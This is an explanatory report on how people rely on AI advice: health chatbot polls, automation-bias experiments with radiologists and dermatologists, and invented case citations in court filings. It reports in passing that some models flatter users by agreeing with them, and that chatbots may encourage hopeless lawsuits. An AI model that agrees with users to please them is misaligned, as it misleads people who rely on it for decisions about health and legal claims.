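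People may have become more confident in their own judgment. In 2024, KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that 56% of adults, and half of those who used AI, were not confident they could tell whether what chatbots told them was true. By June 2026, KFF found that most users of AI and social media were confident they could tell true health information from false, and that few took steps to check it. The two polls covered different groups, so they don't establish a trend. Still, people who believe they can spot errors have less reason to look for them, and the experiments give little support for that belief.

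### Who asks, and why

KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI about their physical or mental health in the past year. Far more had asked a health professional (80%) or used a search engine (68%). Among the AI users, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted quick information, and 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. Only 18% said a major reason was that they thought AI was as reliable as a health professional.

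People may rely on AI for health advice because they lack medical knowledge or because they lack a doctor. Nearly everyone who isn't a clinician lacks medical knowledge, but a person with a doctor can ignore the chatbot or ask the doctor to check its advice. Someone who can't afford a doctor may use a chatbot even while doubting it.

In the KFF poll, 19% of AI health users said cost was a major reason they used AI, and 18% said a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Each group is about 6% of all US adults, and the two probably overlap. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that a small share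 of people in a Gallup survey also said they used AI because care was hard to get.

Adults with higher incomes and more education used AI for health more often in KFF's June poll, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*, so use overall is not concentrated among disadvantaged people. But uninsured adults used it more than insured adults. In the March poll, 40% of uninsured adults had asked an AI about their health, compared with 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. That difference seems to come mainly from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured adults had used AI, compared with 14% of insured adults. KFF found no difference by insurance in the use of AI for physical health. Uninsured adults also tend to be younger, which may explain part of the pattern.

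These polls give only indirect evidence about how reliance relates to competence, because they didn't test medical knowledge, and education and income are poor measures of whether someone knows which symptoms are dangerous. The polls show that lack of access leads some people to rely on AI, but not that people who know less about medicine ask it more often.

Access also affects whether anyone catches the AI's mistakes. Of the people who had used AI for a physical health question, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider about it, compared with 42% for mental health. Not following up can be the right choice, since many complaints get better without treatment. But people who asked an AI because they couldn't get an appointment presumably followed up less often, so a provider is less likely to correct any mistakes the AI made.

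### When no doctor is available

For someone who can't see a doctor, an AI only needs to be better than a web search or their own judgment. A web search may not be very hard to improve on. Sayres and colleagues cite an experiment in which searching the internet changed few people's minds about a diagnosis or the care they needed, and helped only slightly. Breda and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 23 online symptom checkers, the question-and-answer tools that preceded chatbots. The symptom checkers listed the correct diagnosis first only 34% of the time.

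The AI in the Fitbit study did much better, with the right diagnosis among its five suggestions in 78% of cases, and in 73% in a separate sample of 1,509 people from the general US population. A list of five is an easier standard than a single diagnosis, so these figures exaggerate the improvement. More impressively, when clinicians read the same conversations and wrote their own lists, the AI's lists were more accurate. Clinicians would normally ask their own questions and examine the patient, so this doesn't show that the AI can replace an appointment, though someone without an appointment wouldn't get the questions or the examination anyway.

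The Oxford result still counts against chatbots here, because people did better with their usual sources. But it is harder to apply now than when Bean and colleagues collected their data. Chatbots have improved, and search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so many people who avoid chatbots read AI answers anyway.

Whether bad advice does harm depends on what the person would otherwise have done. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. Someone who would have stayed at home during an emergency loses little if the tool tells them to see a doctor within a day or two, and may gain a great deal if it sends them to hospital. The same advice to wait could seriously harm someone who was about to go to hospital. A person with no insurance may be more likely to stay at home, in which case even a tool with this error rate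 could help them.

That argument assumes the AI advises people without access as well as it advises everyone else. In the earlier tests by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, chatbots answered some questions less accurately for users described as less educated. The ChatGPT Health test found no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care on the tool's advice, but the results were too imprecise to rule out differences large enough to matter.

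People who have a doctor can use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment, where the doctor can catch its mistakes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment that Google offered to 5,960 US adults. It compared a chatbot that had minimal instructions with two that guided people through preparing for a visit. People who used the guided versions were more likely to feel ready for the appointment and confident about what to ask. Clinicians judged the guided conversations more comprehensive and better matched to the patient's situation, and they judged all three versions similarly safe.

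*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a registered Chinese trial, may offer the most useful comparison for people without a doctor. Participants first guess a diagnosis and a level of care without help, then use either the chatbot DeepSeek or an ordinary search engine. This would measure what each tool adds to a person's own judgment, but no results appear to be available yet.

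## Clinicians using diagnostic AI outside their expertise

Researchers can test how clinicians respond to an AI's advice without depending on how well a patient describes the symptoms. They give every clinician the same images or notes from cases with a known diagnosis. They also know each clinician's level of experience and which of the AI's suggestions are wrong, often because they added the errors on purpose.

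Researchers can then measure reliance in the usual way, by whether clinicians switch to correct advice and keep their own correct answers when the advice is wrong. This requires a diagnosis the clinician made without the AI. Some researchers ask for one just before they show the AI's suggestion. Others have clinicians read the same cases with and without the AI, several weeks apart. Asking for an answer first may make clinicians harder to sway than in normal work, because they have already committed to a diagnosis.

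Researchers who deliberately add errors to an AI's output can test whether inexperienced clinicians catch them, but not whether the AI normally makes mistakes on the cases those clinicians find hard. Testing that requires studying the errors the AI makes on its own.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had set the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

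| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of only five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. When the suggestions were correct, this group scored less than 3 percentage points below the very experienced group, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would hardly notice the difference in skill. When the suggestions were wrong, the gap grew to about 26 points. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests.

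Experience helped, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The AI may not have caused all of those errors. The comparison is with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from participants not having the help of a correct suggestion.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. The system was also wrong 30% of the time after the first ten mammograms. Radiologists would probably learn to distrust a real system that was wrong that often, but they might find rare errors harder to catch, as viewers of road scenes missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

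### Who gains from good advice on skin lesions

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020), 302 people from 41 countries sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. More than half were board-certified dermatologists, and the rest included trainees and general practitioners. They answered first alone and then again after seeing the probability an AI assigned to each diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

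The least experienced participants gained the most, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation. The least experienced also changed their first diagnosis more often (in 26% of cases, compared with 15% for the most experienced), but they had more wrong answers to change, so this isn't necessarily overreliance.

Tschandl and colleagues inferred participants' confidence from how quickly they answered. When the AI contradicted experts, they changed their diagnosis 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they were not. The least experienced participants tended to accept the AI's answer even when they were confident. Confident experts were usually right and gained nothing from the AI, while unsure experts gained about 13 points. Confidence was therefore a useful guide to when experts should take advice, but it gave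 beginners little protection against wrong advice.

Tschandl and colleagues then altered the probabilities so that the AI favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The 155 participants in this test had a median gain of 9.5% with the normal AI and a median loss of 6.3% with the altered one. Every experience group was susceptible, including experts.

Later research also found that less skilled clinicians gain most from skin-cancer AI. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review that pooled 12 studies, found the largest improvement among clinicians who weren't dermatologists. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* reports accuracy gains of 17% for clinicians with low competency, 12% for medium competency and 6% for high competency.

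In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the AI helped most with a condition that people often misdiagnose. Accuracy rose by 31.5 points on a category that includes pigmented actinic keratoses, which result from long-term sun damage. People probably concentrate on the lesion, while the AI also used the surrounding skin, where the damage shows. When the researchers taught medical students to look at that skin too, their accuracy on these lesions rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. People learned from the AI's strength in an area where they were weak, whereas participants in the news experiment lost skill after using a chatbot.

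### Light and dark skin

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, tested whether AI also helps doctors with patients they diagnose less well. Their main analysis covered 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors. Each doctor looked at photographs of skin diseases and listed up to three possible diagnoses, most likely first. If the AI's suggestion differed from the doctor's answer, the doctor could put it first, add it to the list or ignore it.

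The table gives results for the eight diseases that made up most of the photographs.

| | Dermatologists | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest diagnosis correct, without AI | 27% | 13% |
| Likeliest diagnosis correct, with AI | 36% | 22% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, without AI | 37% | 17% |
| Correct diagnosis anywhere on the list, with AI | 60% | 47% |

Groh and colleagues found that, without AI, doctors were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With AI, that gap grew by five points among primary care doctors but did not increase significantly among dermatologists. The AI was about equally accurate on both, at 58% on dark skin and 56% on light skin. The gap widened because primary care doctors benefited less from its advice when the patient had dark skin, not because they and the AI shared a weakness.

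Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about how disease looks on dark skin to judge which of the AI's suggestions they can rule out. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin also widened when the researchers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere on the doctor's list. A wrong suggestion can't lower that score, because the doctor's own diagnoses stay on the list, so primary care doctors were probably rejecting more correct suggestions on dark skin (underreliance). Their accuracy on dark skin still improved, since their average gain was nine points and the gap grew by only five.

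Doctors replaced a correct first choice with the AI's wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases where the AI was wrong. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because doctors rarely ranked the right diagnosis first before seeing the AI's suggestion. When none of their own diagnoses was right, dermatologists put the AI's wrong suggestion first 10% of the time, and primary care doctors did so 14% of the time. The experiment also encouraged caution, because Groh and colleagues told participants that the AI was not perfectly accurate and showed them the correct diagnosis after every photograph.

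The order of the buttons also affected accuracy. Some doctors saw the option to keep their own list at the top, while others saw the option to put the AI's suggestion first in their list. When using the AI, dermatologists who saw the "keep" option at the top were 12 points less accurate than those who saw the other option there, a bigger difference than the nine points the AI had added on average.

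Instead of using AI, a generalist may be able to refer the patient to a specialist, and dermatologists working alone (27%) still did better than primary care doctors with the AI (22%). The researchers also tested a version of the AI in which they had corrected 65% of its mistakes. Primary care doctors using that version beat unaided dermatologists by four points. Generalists seem to have been somewhat aware of their own weakness, since they were 4.4 points more likely to refer patients with dark skin to a dermatologist.

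### Radiologists whose experience predicted nothing

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a simple link between inexperience and benefit from AI. The study covered 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They estimated the probability of each of 15 possible findings, such as a collapsed lung, with or without seeing the AI's estimate. Some radiologists did better with the AI and others did worse. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and having used AI before did not reliably predict who benefited, separately or together.

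The radiologists' accuracy without AI did not predict how much AI helped them either. Yu and colleagues show how easily researchers could wrongly conclude that it does. A radiologist who misreads a case by bad luck will probably do better on a second reading, with or without AI. So if researchers use the same cases to measure both skill and improvement, weak radiologists will seem to gain most even if the AI does nothing.

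To avoid this, Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between unaided error and improvement. Each extra point of error seemed to add about a third of a point of improvement. The logic-question experiment by He and colleagues had a specific form of this problem, because they sorted people by scores that the AI's advice had already affected. But the problem can't explain the results for mammograms and skin lesions, because those researchers grouped people by experience instead of by score.

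These experiments disagree partly because they measured different things. Yu and colleagues asked who gained on average, and the AI was usually close to correct. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference answer on a 0-to-100 scale, the AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When its estimate was off by more than 80 points, it increased their error by about 17 points. But only 371 readings had AI errors that large, compared with more than 176,000 with small ones, so the average is weak evidence of who resists seriously wrong advice. Juniors could gain more than seniors from good advice, lose more from bad advice, and still have the same average gain.

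The participants also differed in experience. Half of the radiologists in the chest X-ray study had more than about six years, while the least experienced mammogram readers had five months. Experience may matter much more at the start of a career than later on.

The way the AI's advice was presented probably also played a part. A radiologist can either accept or reject a suggested BI-RADS category, but can move partway towards a suggested probability. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, people changed their minds more often when the AI gave its preferred diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. They benefited from seeing a probability for each diagnosis, but not from seeing only the chance that a lesion was malignant.

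*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) reports that a language model multiplied the odds of a correct stroke treatment decision by about four for junior doctors who weren't stroke specialists, and by about three for senior non-specialists. Gains for expert specialists were small enough to be due to chance. A senior doctor working outside their field may therefore benefit almost as much as a junior one, though this comparison doesn't show which of them is better at catching the model's mistakes.

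### Trials since 2025

Three recent experiments compared how less and more experienced clinicians respond to wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with a cancer risk estimate attributed to AI, and half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. Ten of the residents were advanced, and all ten had completed a rotation in breast imaging.

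Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used false alarms from a commercial AI. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans both with and without the AI, looking for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst.

The third experiment took place in a simulated intensive care ward with a mannequin as the patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to choose drug and fluid doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians then saw an AI recommendation for each patient, which was unsafe in two of the six cases.

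| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Correct choice of next step: right estimate → wrong estimate | 77% → 45% | 91% → 89% |
| Kim and colleagues | False alarms rated "certainly not present": without AI → with AI | 63% → 23% | 63% → 63% |
| Festor and colleagues | Unsafe recommendations stopped | 79% | 83% |

In the breast-imaging experiment, the AI's errors were most dangerous when it underestimated the risk of a malignant case. Early-stage residents then chose the correct next step 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was right. They had some doubt about the wrong estimates, rating their confidence in them at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for correct ones. Advanced residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at 1. Even when residents put the patient in the right risk category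 despite a wrong estimate, they chose the next step that fitted the AI's error in 19% of cases.

The aneurysm study better isolates the effect of experience. Without AI, the groups were about equally good at dismissing the spots the AI wrongly marked. With AI, the beginners became much more suspicious of those spots and recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for them, up from 9. The change among moderately experienced radiologists was smaller and could have been due to chance. So the beginners could often read these spots correctly on their own, but gave up that judgment when the AI marked them.

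But the beginners also gained the most. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. A missed aneurysm can be fatal, while an unnecessary MRI scan usually means only lost time, expense and worry, so the AI probably still helped them overall. All of these figures are rough because each group had only three radiologists. Two of the nine radiologists also said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it.

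Festor and colleagues found no significant difference between juniors and seniors. The AI's unsafe recommendations were extreme overdoses or underdoses, which are easier to recognise than a slightly wrong risk category. Physicians also chose a dose before seeing the AI's and knew that nobody had tested the system on new patients. Juniors asked for a second opinion far more often than seniors, 70% against 28%. Juniors stopped or sought a second opinion on 94% of the unsafe recommendations, and seniors 91%. An unsure junior doctor can ask a senior one, but a patient using a chatbot at home usually can't.

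Wrong AI advice tends to sway junior clinicians more than senior ones, at least in imaging and when the error isn't obvious. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested 259 US clinicians and reports a similar difference between professions. Inaccurate AI predictions made both physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, less accurate in their treatment decisions, but the effect was larger for the advanced practice providers.

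Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six written cases. Physicians shown recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 14 points lower than those shown the original recommendations. As with the mammograms, some of that difference arose because the first group missed out on useful advice, not because the errors misled them.

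### Experts and persuasive sources

Experienced doctors can also give up correct answers, especially when the AI seems to have evidence. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians, 20 of whom had at least ten years of experience after residency. The physicians answered questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again.

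Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in 8 of 23.

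These physicians followed the usual advice to check the sources. This also helped them adopt correct answers. They accepted 77% of the model's corrections when a source seemed to support them, and 34% otherwise. However, Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which sources looked convincing. A physician who already found the model's answer plausible may have judged its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference.

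Before language models, experts also sometimes gave up right answers when an AI disagreed with them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), 12 board-certified dermatologists classified images as melanoma or harmless moles with help from an image-recognition system. When they were initially right and the system was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. That is close to the 35% in the experiment with cited sources, although the tasks were very different.

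### Errors that clinicians and AI share

In a study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians' language model was wrong on 20% of the questions that they had first answered wrongly, but on only 9% of those they had first answered correctly. Some of this overlap in errors probably comes from rare conditions. Language models without reference material did worse on several of the less common groups of skin disease, which many doctors also seldom see. Giving the models access to textbooks, guidelines and case reports helped most with those groups, so better access to information can reduce this overlap.

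AI can also fail because an image differs from its training images. The system tested by Tschandl and colleagues gave the correct specific diagnosis for 76% of standard images but only 54% of photographs taken by patients. Some of those photographs were of poor quality, and others showed types of lesion missing from the training images. Poor photographs probably hinder doctors too, but a doctor may not know which types of lesion the AI wasn't trained on.

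Lung pathology provides the clearest example of clinicians and AI making errors on the same cases. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an experiment in which four senior and four junior pathologists read the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. In 93 of those, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so counting all 93 as overreliance would probably overstate it.

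Pathologists working alone were wrong in at least 68% of the readings where the AI erred, compared with at most 18% of all readings. The exact overlap between their errors and the AI's is uncertain, because eight people read the same cases and the 120 readings may come from as few as 15 cases.

Even so, the AI did far more good than harm. Pathologists changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 readings, and abandoned a right one because of an AI error in 12 readings. An AI that makes few errors can therefore help its users a great deal, even if most of its errors are ones they also make. When both make the same error, the main danger is that the pathologist may treat the AI's agreement as independent evidence and not ask a colleague.

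## People without lawyers using AI in court

A self-represented litigant usually has no colleague to ask about an AI's answer. But the judge and the opposing side read the litigant's filings and often know much more law. AI errors are therefore more likely to be noticed in court than in a private medical decision, though usually only after the litigant has signed the document and become responsible for it.

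### What a citation does and how a model invents one

Courts in countries such as the US and Britain generally follow earlier decisions, so a filing needs to cite decisions that support its argument. For example, the citation "995 F.2d 348" points to page 348 of volume 995 in a published series of US federal decisions. The judge and the other side can look up the decision and check whether it supports the argument.

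A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Because citations follow a rigid format, it can produce a convincing case name, volume and page number for a case that never existed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the false citations found in court filings into five kinds:

- The case doesn't exist.
- The case name and the volume and page number belong to two different cases.
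- The case is real, but the cited page doesn't support the point.
- The quotation doesn't appear in the decision.
- The case is real but doesn't support the argument.

A database search can expose an invented case or a mismatched name. To find other errors, someone has to read the decision and understand it well enough to tell the court's ruling from, say, its summary of an argument it rejected. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson add that many US decisions are available only through Westlaw or Lexis, which charge for access. A litigant who can't find a case in a free database therefore can't be sure it is fake. Free databases also often lack the official page numbers.

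Some litigants don't know they need to check the AI's output. "I didn't know AI could be wrong at first," one told Reuters, according to DK Law's *AI Is Killing Court Cases Across America*.

### Where legal AI makes most errors

In a test published in 2024, Matthew Dahl and colleagues asked language models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The models did worse on little-known cases, and worse on lower-court decisions than on Supreme Court decisions. They also often failed to correct a mistaken legal assumption in the question. When Liu and colleagues checked 300 of the models' statements about what a case had decided, only 42 were right.

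Those models are now old, but the pattern matters for people without lawyers. A tenant fighting an eviction is more likely to need a local court's decision than a famous Supreme Court one. The tenant is also more likely than a lawyer to ask a question based on a mistake about the law.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, then checked more than 8,000 citations for invented cases and mismatched names. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. These rates include only those two kinds of error, so the full error rates were higher.

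Even a low rate of false citations can make a whole document unsafe. If errors occurred independently, a filing with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate, and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Real errors probably cluster in some documents, which would lower these chances. But Liu and colleagues found that newer models include more citations per document and draw them from less famous cases, which take longer to check.

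Legal research products retrieve real documents before the model answers, to keep it from making things up. They still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time in tests by Varun Magesh and colleagues, published in 2025 and cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Newer models may do better. Gubailovsky's Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study, not specifically about law, in which the newest models hardly ever invented references but had become more inclined to agree with the user.

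### Who appears in the database of invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions, mainly ones in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries on 12 October. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). It is tempting to conclude that people without legal training are more careless with AI, but the number of entries for each group depends on three things:

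entries = AI-assisted filings × share with invented material × share of those that a court notices and discusses

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings either group has made. If self-represented people had made 60,000 and lawyers 20,000, the database would contain 1.5% of the self-represented filings and 2.9% of the lawyers' filings, so lawyers would look worse. If the totals were reversed, the rates would be 4.4% for self-represented people and 1.0% for lawyers.

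Courts may also notice errors by self-represented people and by lawyers at different rates. Self-represented people often face a law firm that has a commercial database and a strong reason to check their citations. But a judge who is about to dismiss a case may not discuss its fake citations. The labels for who is self-represented are also imperfect. Charlotin lists Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's disbarred former lawyer, as self-represented, although Cohen's attorney filed the three fake citations that Cohen had found with Google Bard.

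Legal training doesn't prevent these errors. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Most British errors this year came from people representing themselves, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), but that report was about a senior Crown prosecutor who had cited an imaginary case.

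The number of new entries worldwide fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. Part of the fall may instead be due to errors becoming harder to find. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, said in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law. Judges may also be less inclined to write about fake citations now that such citations are common.

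### An appeal with 22 invented cases

In *Kruse v. Karlen*, which a Missouri appeals court decided in February 2024, Karlen appealed without a lawyer. To save money, he hired an online consultant, supposedly an attorney, to prepare his filings, and the consultant used generative AI. The brief cited 24 cases, at least 22 of which did not exist, and misstated several statutes.

In a later filing, Karlen explained how the brief had been written. He denied any intent to mislead the court but accepted responsibility. The court dismissed his appeal, which left the judgment he was challenging in place, and ordered him to pay $10,000 in damages for a frivolous appeal.

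Karlen had tried to get human help, so he didn't exactly choose to rely on AI. But he couldn't tell that the consultant's work was worthless, and he would have had the same difficulty judging a chatbot's work.

His penalty was unusually heavy. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the US had received monetary sanctions since the second half of 2023, a small share of those in the database. Courts often give a warning first. In *Dukuray v. Experian*, a federal court in New York only warned a plaintiff who had cited three fake cases, because she had no lawyer and probably didn't know the risks of AI.

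Telling people that they have cited fake cases doesn't give them the ability to check the next ones. In a 2024 Wisconsin appeal, a credit union pointed out that the cases cited by a self-represented woman named Mehlhorn did not exist. She replied with eight new cases, four of which also appeared to be fictitious. She may not have known how to check them. The court admonished her but still considered her arguments. A lawyer in Alabama, who should have known how to check, did much the same in 2026, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. After learning that he had cited a made-up case, he promised not to do it again and then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

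### More lawsuits without lawyers

Invented citations are the most visible failure, but AI may also affect who goes to court and how well they do. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners.

To measure AI use, the researchers randomly selected 200 complaints, the documents that start lawsuits, from each year from 2019 to 2026. They removed the court's standard header and ran the rest through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. They counted a complaint as flagged if Pangram gave any probability above zero that AI had produced it. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022.

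| | Before 2023 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled complaints flagged as containing AI text | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% | 18.0% |
| Self-represented cases filed per fiscal year | 23,210 on average | 27,370 | 31,478 | 41,490 | – |
| Self-represented share of all cases | About 11% | 11.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% | – |

The 18% comes from a sample that includes complaints by both lawyers and people without them, so it is not the share of self-represented people who use AI. The sample probably contains too many complaints by lawyers, because legal professionals contribute much of the archive it comes from. If people without lawyers use AI more than lawyers do, their rate is higher than 18%.

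Nearly all of the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where writing a clear account of what happened is a large part of the work. There was little change in the number of patent and securities cases. The number of cases with lawyers stayed about level, so there is no sign that many people replaced their lawyers with a chatbot.

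We would expect this if AI had made complaints easier to write, but Shah and Levy acknowledge that they can't prove it. Everyone got access to these models at about the same time, so there is no comparison group, and the court records don't show which filers used AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that economic hardship could explain the growth equally well, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. But hardship would mainly increase the number of self-represented defendants, which fell slightly.

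Georgetown Law's other explanation fits better. Federal agencies cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law in 2025, which may have left more people to sue for themselves. But the self-represented share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, before those cuts. Georgetown Law also warns that AI detectors can misjudge the writing of people whose first language isn't English. It is reassuring that only one of 800 older complaints was wrongly flagged, but perhaps few of them were written by people with a different first language.

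### More polished complaints, but not more wins

Shah and Levy compared the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, before and after capable chatbots arrived. Judges dismissed about 60% of these cases before and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

Outcomes could have stayed stable even if AI changed the quality of cases. AI might have improved people's filings while drawing in people with weaker claims, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so many more people without lawyers reached a settlement, even though their chances of doing so hardly changed. Some of those people might otherwise never have sued.

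In *The New Pro Se*, Or Cohen-Sasson scored each of 12,842 complaints by self-represented people on three features typical of AI writing: even sentence length, a varied vocabulary and frequent use of certain words. His main comparison covers complaints written since ChatGPT's release that did not use a standard court form.

| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
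| From people not seen earlier in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, of cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law, but judges dismissed them more often. The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. The outcome figures exclude cases that had not ended, including many recent ones.

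These results don't show that AI made anyone's case worse. People whose claims were too weak to attract a lawyer may have been the most likely to use a chatbot, and the unflagged group must include some people who used AI without it showing in their writing style. Better drafting may also bring little benefit, because US judges have to read filings from people without lawyers generously and overlook technical faults. Better drafting also can't supply missing facts or give a court jurisdiction it lacks.

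Cohen-Sasson offers another explanation in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. The work of writing a complaint used to discourage people with weak cases, and a lawyer might have warned them off. Chatbots remove that work and tend to agree with the user. If he is right, the most harmful AI error may be encouraging people to bring hopeless cases, which checking the citations would not reveal.

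The larger share of first-time filers suggests that people rely on AI more when they have less experience of court, but the evidence is weak because someone new to the sample may have sued elsewhere. People who filed flagged complaints were not noticeably more likely to be poor. About 27% of them had asked the court to waive its fee, compared with 24% of other filers, and the difference could be due to chance.

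### Whether laypeople trust AI legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments, with 288 participants in total, on how people in the UK respond to legal advice. In the first two, participants read legal problems about traffic, planning and property, with advice written by either a lawyer or a language model, and rated how willing they would be to act on it. When they didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the language model's than the lawyer's.

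In the third experiment, participants did better than chance at identifying which advice came from the AI. The preference for the AI's advice therefore can't be explained simply by the two kinds of advice looking alike. But each experiment had different participants, so the results don't show that anyone preferred the AI's advice because they recognised it.

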